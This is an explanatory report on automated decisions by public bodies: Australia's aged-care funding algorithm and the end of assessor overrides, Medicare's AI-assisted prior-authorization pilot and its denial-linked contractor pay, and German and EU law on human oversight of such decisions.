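An assessor from an organisation contracted by the department asks what the person can do alone and what help they already have. The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated tests, including a mobility index and a depression scale, and enters the answers in the tool.

An algorithm then works out the funding level in three layers, according to talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first layer identifies the person's functional abilities. The second accounts for how well their present help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", complications that make one person's care harder than another's when both have the same abilities and help.

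For example, two widowers might both be unable to cook or shower alone. If one has a daughter next door who helps him every day, the second layer would count fewer of his needs as unmet. The third layer might move the other man further up the scale if he also has early dementia.

The algorithm either sets a funding level or classifies the person as ineligible. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long they wait for Support at Home. An *assessment delegate*, who holds the legal power to make the decision, then approves the result.

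The audit office calls the algorithm rules-based, and it does not learn while in use, but the department built it on more than 22,000 assessments from a trial. Its third layer consists of regression equations, which give each factor a weight. Anyone with the complete equations and a person's answers could check the result by hand.

### An override button for other purposes

The tool still has an override function. Assessors can use it to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term services, such as restorative or end-of-life care, but they have to enter a reason. In its guidance, the department tells assessors not to use it to move someone from, for example, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department also said it would monitor overrides and raise any breaches of the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts.

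The released emails and talking points give a legal reason for this. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act requires delegates to classify people by criteria in the rules made under the Act, and Rule 81-10 sets those criteria for each level. The department reads these provisions as leaving no room to recommend or approve any ongoing level except the one the algorithm produces.

Officials expected objections and drafted answers in a briefing for the launch. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer cited the 22,000 assessments, the judgement assessors use when they fill in the tool, and the department's plans to monitor and update the algorithm. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, though assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests.

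The department withheld its legal advice and much of its internal discussion, so the documents show more about the legal position than about the policy choice behind it. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry in April 2026 that the government made that choice in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well before the emails.

### What the delegate's signature adds

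The government defends the design mainly on grounds of fairness, arguing that people with similar needs should receive similar funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Since the money is limited, a generous assessor in one town leaves less for people elsewhere. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the system was delivering "faster, more equitable and fairer outcomes", Aged Care Insite reported. He said there were around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026 and stressed that qualified assessors carried them out.

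Fairness is a serious argument for removing the override, but removing it standardises only the last step, where the algorithm treats the same answers the same way. Two assessors can still record different answers for the same person, and experts disagree even when they use well-designed tests, according to a commentary in Aged Care Insite.

As the department says, the process uses clinical judgement, but that judgement affects the funding level only through the answers to set questions. If an assessor notices something important that no question covers, they can write it down, but it won't be included in the calculation. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked the department's representatives what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and it did not use their qualitative observations.

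The delegate's signature adds even less human judgment. A delegate can have a wrong entry corrected, or approve one of the short-term or residential services. But if the answers are accurate and the resulting funding level seems too low, the delegate can't choose another. So although every case formally has a human in the loop, the funding level is in substance an automated decision.

The assessor and the delegate are also the people the family can see, so they risk becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the anger for a result that neither could change. The ministers and senior officials who chose the criteria and made them binding should answer for it.

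Critics have compared the tool with Robodebt. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reported that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in February whether his reforms were "robo aged care". Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's own aged care advisory panel, made a similar comparison. Unlike Robodebt, which contradicted social security law, this algorithm has express support in the aged care rules. This makes a bad result harder to challenge, since the person assessed cannot simply argue that the department broke the law.

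### Reviews that run the same formula again

By April 2026 the tool had drawn hundreds of complaints and concerns from assessors, families and advocacy groups, according to MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). The organisation represents people with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the body. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr told parliament about a person with the disease who had sought more support.

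Some complaints are about waiting times, which depend on the priority algorithm. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait. Other complaints are about funding levels. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* was written by someone whose partner has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner went from level 3 of four under the old system to level 3 of eight under the new one, with much less support.

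The petition also cites a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already qualified for. Those deaths are grounds for serious criticism of the supply of care, but they happened before the override ended.

Someone who disagrees with their classification has 28 days to ask the department in writing to review it. A delegate who finds an error in an assessment can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. In June 2026 the government changed how errors could be corrected, but HelloCare considered the change inadequate.

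Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes for requests to review a decision:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reviewer confirmed the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer changed the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed or set aside 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59%. This rate can't be applied to all classifications, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review. The other 317 requests ended without a ruling on the decision itself.

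A reviewer has to apply the same section of the Act and the same rule as the original delegate. If the assessor wrongly recorded that one of the invented widowers could shower alone, the reviewer can correct the answer and rerun the algorithm, which may raise the widower's level. But if every answer was right and the level is still too low for him to live safely, rerunning the algorithm will produce the same level.

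Most of the 132 requests that succeeded probably did so because information was wrong or missing, since a reviewer could hardly reject the formula. Some of the 92 confirmed decisions may have left people with clinically inadequate funding even though their answers were accurate. Clare Sullivan, MND Australia's chief executive, warned that an investigation limited to complaints could miss the problem in the algorithm.

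### What the trials tested

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside funding assessments without setting the funding directly. It said it would be prudent to run any such system for a period before letting it determine funding, and left open whether the system would ever be good enough to replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry did not examine the model that the department later built from the data.

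The review also found that fewer than 3% of the assessments included the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because most people did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. One of these tests was the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, the sort of culturally appropriate test that officials later recommended when they ruled out an override for First Nations people.

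Taylor Fry understood that further testing would help the department decide how much control a person should keep over the final decision. The department planned to start using the classification framework in July 2024. The 2024–25 budget came out that May, so the government decided to end the override before the government had any results from regular use of the framework.

Senators later heard that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its rollout, Aged Care Guide reported. The department cites the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. The two accounts can be reconciled. The department tested the questions and gathered data with earlier versions of the tool and under earlier legislation, but it did not test the final algorithm under the conditions that began in November 2025, when assessors lost the power to correct it.

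A more basic problem, according to the commentary in Aged Care Insite, is that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need. The commentary also argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. Errors in the same direction do add up, but random errors partly cancel out. If several tests miss the early signs of dementia, for example, the algorithm will consistently underestimate the needs of people at that stage. The commentary suggests that this is happening and that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would.

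### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. On 26 October, the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman had made a different kind of finding, of unlawfulness, in the case of job seekers' payments.

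Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. The Ombudsman wrote that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was for a route to review, plain-language explanations and public access to business rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

A year earlier, in an email of 19 October 2025 about the first of those recommendations, a departmental official had written that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official also noted that the rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. Both descriptions of the algorithm were accurate, because the department could read the formula but the people it applied to could not.

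The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. Until experts can do so, a family can check the answers entered into the tool but not the calculation.

The investigation supports the complaint that people cannot understand or challenge the tool's results. It did not test whether those results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so it does not show how many people receive too little care.

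The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### Where the override stands in December 2026

Assessors still cannot change an ongoing funding level. Twenty-one federal politicians from across party lines have signed an open letter asking for human oversight to return, and the Senate has passed a non-binding motion on the issue. Aged Care Guide reported that Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokesperson, introduced a bill in the Senate to restore the override. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill, but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, which must also pass it before it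 can become law.

In an interim report in November, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee blamed the tool's scoring for severe delays in care that raised costs and put older people in hospital.

An override could correct a priority category that was too low, but it would not add places or carers. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside other problems: long waits for services, rising prices and the fees people have to pay.

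Mark Butler, the health and ageing minister, has promised a smaller change, an escalation pathway for people with particularly complex needs. He also defended the assessment system as a clear recommendation of the royal commission into aged care. As Taylor Fry summarises it, the commission recommended replacing the existing assessment processes with a single one. That does not require the government to stop assessors from overriding the result. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported in July that a concession on the tool had failed to satisfy its critics.

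The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, with a report due in parliament in the first half of 2027. The January route's value will depend on whether the person hearing the case can choose a different level. If rule 81-10 still determines the outcome, the new reviewer will have the same difficulty as the old ones. Even a reviewer with that power will help only people whose cases count as exceptional, though results can also be wrong in ordinary cases.

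### What an override would correct, and what it could cost

An override would help most when the answers are accurate but the formula still misjudges the person's needs. A rare disease that progresses quickly is a likely example, because the thousands of typical assessments used to build the formula may include few people like that. An assessor who knows the disease can see that the person's current abilities are a poor guide to what they will need next month.

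But assessors make mistakes too, and an override lets those mistakes back in. Imagine that the algorithm assesses 1,000 people and sets the level too low for 100 of them. Assessors with an override notice 70 of these and correct them. They also feel sorry for some people whose level was right, and wrongly raise 5% of the other 900, which is 45 people. The total number of errors falls from 100 to 75:

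(100 − 70) + 45 = 75

Now suppose the algorithm had set the level too low for only 40 people. The same assessors would correct 28 of them and wrongly raise 48 of the other 960, and errors would rise from 40 to 60:

(40 − 28) + 48 = 60

Whether an override improves accuracy therefore depends on the algorithm's error rate, which nobody has published. The two kinds of error also do different harm. Someone with too little support may fall or end up in hospital, while giving someone too much leaves a little less money for everyone still waiting. A government could reasonably accept a few more errors in total if fewer people were left with too little support.

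The wording of the power also matters. One professional can check a finding of "clinically inappropriate" against another's opinion, but "not in the older person's best interests" is a much looser test, since almost anyone would be better off with more help at home. Delegates who took it literally could justify raising nearly every level, and the limited budget would run out sooner.

Overrides could also favour people who argue well or have a determined family. The Ombudsman's staff had seen in interviews about job seekers' penalties how much depended on people's ability to speak up for themselves. The department could limit this by requiring written clinical reasons and a second opinion, and by comparing override rates between regions and groups. The software already prompts for a reason, so part of the record would be easy to keep.

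Banning overrides may not keep individual judgement out. An assessor who is sure a result is wrong can still go back and score the person as slightly frailer. If assessors do this, the department gets the inconsistency of an override without a written reason. There is no evidence of how often this happens, and it would be hard to detect.

The department has also given up an easy way to find the algorithm's mistakes. When assessors could override a level, each override marked a case worth checking. Even without restoring overrides, the department could ask assessors to record the level they would have chosen, then follow up the people for whom that level differed most from the algorithm's. If those people were more likely to go into hospital or lose the ability to live at home, that would be strong evidence that the assessors were right.

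## Medicare's AI-assisted treatment approvals in the United States

Since January 2026, private companies have used AI to help decide whether Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, will pay for certain treatments in six states. A clinician must confirm every denial, whereas in Australian aged care nobody may change the formula's result. But the clinician works for a company that earns money only when it denies a request.

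The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one contractor per state, and is due to run through 2031. In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, doctors had rarely needed *prior authorization*, meaning approval before treatment. The few exceptions included implanted spinal stimulators and recurring ambulance rides, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026).

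The pilot adds approval requirements for treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections in the spine for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis and, in some participating states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Emergency and inpatient-only services are exempt. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, counts 13 services and describes the change's effect on Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. Every quarter Curry drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he needed approval first, and had to make the trip again about a month later. When his clinic asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, he stayed at home.

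### From request to decision

A doctor sends the request and the patient's records to the state's contractor, directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the contractor compares the records with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. It should normally answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval is valid for 120 days.

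CMS invited the contractors to use AI, including machine learning. Outsiders know little about what each company has built or what data it used, so they cannot tell how much the software follows fixed rules and how much it learned from past cases. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible, so an approval can be a fully automated decision. Before a denial goes out, a licensed clinician must review the request and confirm that it fails the criteria.

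If the software wrongly approves a request, Medicare loses some money, but a wrong denial can leave someone in pain. CMS therefore involves a human in denials, which is a sensible way to divide the work. Because of this human role, Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, prefers to call the reviews AI-assisted.

Doctors can also skip the request, treat the patient and send Medicare the bill. The claims processor then holds the payment while the contractor asks for the records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply. A clinician reviews the claim, and the contractor may decide against it after the doctor has already done the work.

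### An appeal that comes only after treatment

After a denial, a doctor can add documents and resubmit the request as often as they like. They can also ask to discuss the resubmission with a clinician who works for the contractor and has expertise in the patient's condition.

Medicare's ordinary appeals system is open only to people with a denied claim, and a claim exists only after treatment. A doctor who wants to appeal must therefore treat the patient without approval, bill Medicare and wait for the claims processor to refuse payment. Before treating, the doctor must notify the patient in writing that Medicare is not expected to cover the treatment. A patient who cannot risk the bill will probably go without treatment, leaving no claim to appeal.

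### What a contractor earns

The guide sets out the payment for each denial that stands:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × q

B is the *regional benchmark*, the average amount Medicare spends in that area when a patient has the treatment, excluding the patient's share. The discount, d, is the proportion of claims for that treatment in the state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. This discount stops contractors from earning money for savings Medicare was making before they arrived. The quality multiplier, q, is 100% for a contractor that scores at least 85% on CMS's quality measures, 95% for a score from 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

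Take an invented treatment with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 4%. A contractor with a top quality score earns:

1,000 × 0.96 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $240

| What happens to the request | What the contractor earns |
|---|---|
| The contractor approves it | $0 |
| The contractor denies it and the denial stands | $240 |
| The contractor denies it, then approves a resubmission within 120 days | $0 |
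| The contractor denies it and loses the later claims appeal | $0, after repaying any money already received |

If the doctor treats first and bills later, CMS uses the same formula with the amount of the denied claim in place of the benchmark. Contractors pay for all their reviews themselves, so a company that approved everything would lose money. Medicare's regular claims processors, by contrast, are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, Hanson notes.

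### How the payment can weaken the clinician's review

A clinician can end up denying good requests without being told to by a manager. Suppose the software marks a request as failing the criteria and the clinician has three minutes for the file. The clinician can agree with one click, but to disagree they have to find the line in the medical record that the software missed. Automation bias already makes agreement more likely. Giving the clinician more time would cost the company money, and the company would lose $240 whenever the clinician used that time to overturn the software.

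How often this happens is unknown. One useful measure would be how often clinicians reject the software's recommendation, but the safeguards in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* do not include it.

CMS relies partly on the loss of payment when a denial is reversed. This discourages denials that doctors are likely to contest, but a wrong denial can still be profitable if enough of them give up. Imagine that a contractor wrongly denies 100 requests for the treatment above. Sixty doctors resubmit and win, which costs the contractor $50 for each extra review, and the other 40 drop the matter:

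(40 × 240) − (60 × 50) = $6,600

A contractor that approved all 100 would have earned nothing. CMS also pays only once per patient for a given treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits. CMS argues that this encourages an accurate first decision, but a contractor that approves a resubmission gives up the payment for its original denial, so it has money at stake when it reconsiders its own decision.

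Poor quality scores cost little. A contractor with 1,000 standing denials and a top score would earn $240,000. With the lowest score, each denial would be worth $216, and 112 additional denials would make up the difference:

1,112 × 216 = $240,192

Audits are a bigger threat. CMS can check decisions against the coverage criteria, withhold payments, demand a plan of correction or expel a company from the pilot. Expulsion would cost the company far more than a 10% cut. Audits work only if CMS finds the wrong denials, including those that no doctor contested.

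The guide also lets a contractor deny a request because of technical errors or insufficient documents. Its conditions for paying contractors do not exclude such denials, although CMS's shorter description mentions only requests that fail the coverage criteria. If the guide lists every condition, a contractor could earn $240 by denying a request because the clinic never sent a scan.

One exemption does align the contractors' interests with those of doctors. From July 2026, contractors were to stop reviewing requests from doctors who had made at least ten and had at least 90% of them approved. Reviewing those doctors' requests costs a contractor money and produces few denials, so it has good reason to exempt them.

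### Denials, waiting times and four warning letters

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced the first batch of about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reported on more than 800 further pages in October.

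Two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to a status report from 30 March. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than half of the requests it decided. Another status report mentions a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks, for procedures they had previously completed in about two. Hospitals have a financial interest in the outcome, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released the survey. But CMS's own letters describe similar delays. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six contractors, and Hanson reported what the letters and replies contained:

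| Contractor and state | Date of letter | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline of 5 February | None released |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and reported meeting deadlines from 28 February |
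| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | It had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None released |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. It later demanded one from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The newsletter article *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* places that demand about six months into the pilot, so it came about four months after Virtix's first warning.

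### Faults of AI and faults of administration

Most of these failures could have happened in an office without AI. Staff or software failed to send letters, and a portal opened late. One doctor's office in Ohio waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, which comes from Medicare's own claims system and should take a day or two. CMS had launched the pilot only six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and a contractor that this was too soon.

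The clearest case is Innovaccer, which told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Approving every request requires no medical judgement, so while this arrangement lasted, any delays in Ohio must have come from handling the requests. In March, Ohio doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited for spinal procedures. These comments came from people who chose to answer a feedback form, so they can't show how common such cases were.

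Virtix's denials are more likely to involve an AI fault, but its clinicians may instead have applied the criteria too strictly, doctors new to the process may have left out documents, or many of the requests may have failed the criteria. An auditor could check by comparing the software's recommendation, the clinician's decision and an independent specialist's opinion for a sample of denied requests. If the software was wrong and the clinician agreed with it, the human review failed too. EFF has asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias.

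### A fall in use of 15 to 20%

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic health records covering more than 300 million patients. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes how they compared monthly use of the targeted treatments among traditional Medicare patients in the six states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it.

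This comparison matters because use was changing elsewhere as well. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes. Spinal steroid injections fell 7% in the pilot states but rose 14% in the others. Had the pilot states followed the others, they would have reached 114% of their earlier level, and instead they reached 93%:

93 ÷ 114 ≈ 0.82

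On these raw figures, patients received about 18% fewer injections than expected from the trend elsewhere. The study estimated a 15% reduction for injections and about 20% for the other targeted treatments combined.

Neprash and Barnett also checked treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did, and found no significant change in their use. In the raw figures, use of these treatments fell 2% in the pilot states and rose 5% elsewhere. A small part of the main effect might therefore have another cause, but prior authorization is the best explanation for most of it. The study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of prior authorization itself, because the comparison states had neither. Reviewers working entirely by hand might have reduced use just as much.

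### Why fewer treatments do not prove the denials right

Suppose doctors would normally have given 1,000 injections and gave 850. The missing 150 could include injections for patients who did not need them, patients who needed them but were wrongly denied, patients whose doctors never asked because of the paperwork, and patients who were still waiting. The study would find a 15% fall whether 140 of those injections were unnecessary or only 10.

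The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the drop in the other treatments only went from 21% to 18%. Contractors may have cleared their backlogs, or doctors may have learned how to complete the requests. Either way, some of the early drop probably had little to do with medical need. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett questioned whether the extra work would be justified if it barely changed who received care.

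To answer that question, researchers would need to know whether patients who went without injections under WISeR had more pain, took more painkillers or ended up having surgery. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* examined an earlier Medicare prior-authorization scheme in this way, covering patients' health outcomes, access to care and total medical costs as well as spending on ambulances.

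Spending figures will also be hard to interpret. Skin substitutes account for most of Medicare's spending on the targeted treatments, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. On the day the pilot began, CMS also changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, and it expected this change to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. Most of any saving on skin substitutes will therefore come from the price change.

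### The agency's defence

CMS argues that unnecessary treatment harms patients as well as taxpayers. An injection or an implanted stimulator can cause pain, bleeding or infection, and some providers have abused Medicare by supplying expensive products to patients who could not benefit. The pilot leaves the coverage rules unchanged, and doctors who follow them now find out in advance whether Medicare expects to pay. CMS also says it chose treatments with published criteria, so doctors can see what they must show in a request.

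The Federal Register notice of the pilot (2025) cites the ambulance scheme as evidence that prior authorization need not harm quality or access, as measured by emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths. This is good evidence that prior authorization can be safe, but weaker evidence for WISeR, because Medicare's regular claims processors reviewed the ambulance requests and had no share in the savings. CMS could keep the clinical criteria, the software and the clinicians but pay a fixed fee for each review. A fixed fee would tempt reviewers to hurry, but they would no longer earn more by denying a request than by approving it.

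### Who answers for a wrong denial

The clinician has the final chance to stop a wrong denial and should answer for approving one carelessly. But the penalties CMS describes apply to companies. A clinician with too many files and a misleading summary could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for managers' choices.

The contractor is accountable to CMS in Bovens's sense, because CMS has demanded explanations from the companies and can stop their payments. Patients have much less power over the contractor. If Curry paid for an injection himself and won his appeal, Medicare would cover the treatment and the contractor would lose its fee for the denial, but the appeal would not compensate him for weeks of pain.

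CMS chose the companies, the payment formula and the launch date, so it should answer for errors that result from those choices. Formally, the regular claims processor still decides each claim, but it bases its approval or denial on the company's decision, according to the Congressional Record (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. GAO also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect.

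Congress has considered ending the pilot but has not done so. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 has kept the pilot running.

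## Laws on automated decisions by public bodies

The agency that runs Medicare chose to have a clinician confirm every denial, and Australia's government chose to stop assessors from overriding the aged-care algorithm. Elsewhere, legislation limits such choices. It may determine whether a machine can decide at all, and Germany has one of the strictest rules on this. It may also set out what the agency must tell the person affected, which EU judgments explain in detail, and who must be able to intervene. Most of these laws rely on a human reviewer to intervene, although there is little evidence that reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

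### Germany: no full automation where an official has a choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has been in force since January 2017. As worded in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, it lets an agency leave a decision entirely to a machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a *margin of assessment*. A margin of assessment is an official's freedom to judge whether a case meets a loosely worded condition, such as whether an exam answer deserves a pass.

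Germany's household fee for public broadcasting is an example of how the two conditions work together. A special provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters issue fee notices automatically, but only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. A computer can look up who lives at an address and whether they have paid.

The test depends on the type of decision, so it applies equally to fixed rules and to machine learning. German law also requires an agency that automates decisions to consider relevant facts the person provides that the automatic procedure would miss. A bill in Baden-Württemberg's state parliament combined this duty with the same section 35a. An agency could comply by adding a comment box to its form and sending any case with a comment to an official.

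German law is less strict about what people must be told. Agencies that issue decisions by machine may skip the usual prior hearing and sometimes the written reasons. Section 35a also does not cover tax or social benefits, so it would not have applied to a German version of Robodebt. The looser rules for those areas allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

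Lawmakers can also satisfy section 35a by abolishing officials' discretion, so a ban on automating discretionary decisions protects people only as long as the legislature wants officials to have that discretion. Australia's aged-care rules did much the same by tying each funding level to the algorithm's result.

### The EU's ban in principle

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as public bodies, and to fixed-rule programs as well as learning systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

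There are exceptions for contracts that require automated decisions, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises. Public bodies will mostly need the last exception. The authorising law must contain safeguards, including measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It must also let the person give their view, challenge the decision and have a human intervene.

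The 2023 judgment made it harder for an agency to claim that a decision is not "solely" automated because an official signs whatever the computer produces. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that gives lenders a score predicting whether someone will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

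The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

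By this reasoning, the funding level in Australian aged care would still be an automated decision even though a delegate signs it, because the delegate cannot choose another level. Medicare's contractors are a harder case, because whether their decisions count as automated would depend on how often their clinicians reject the software's recommendation. The judgment also leaves open how strongly a person must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

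### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a judgment in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It did so because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

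A Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU set a different standard, according to the full judgment on the legal database BAILII. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

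A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally refused access to trade secrets, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

An explanation of this kind could have exposed Robodebt quickly. Anyone who had worked for only half the year would have seen the error if told "we divided your yearly pay evenly across 26 fortnights". But an explanation can be easy to understand and still be false, as CK's apparently was, and somebody has to rerun the calculation to find out. A law therefore solves only part of the problem unless it gives individuals the plain account and auditors the formula.

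### The AI Act's oversight duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers a narrower range of technology. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce an output (quoted in full in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore not have covered Robodebt's software or the program that cancelled job seekers' payments.

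Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists many of these, including systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. It also lists systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, set the order in which they go out, or triage emergency patients.

Makers must design such systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If software ranks a caller with a tight chest as low priority, the dispatcher must be able to ignore the ranking and send an ambulance.

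The Act lets the form of oversight vary with the risk and the setting, so the dispatcher does not have to approve every ranking, and a human on the loop may be enough. This is reasonable in an emergency service, because patients may not have time to wait for approval. But if the system ranks a caller too low, a dispatcher who works down the list from the top may reach that caller too late.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few weeks before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

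| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems on the annex's list, including benefits, emergency calls and triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were on the market or in use before the relevant date above | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

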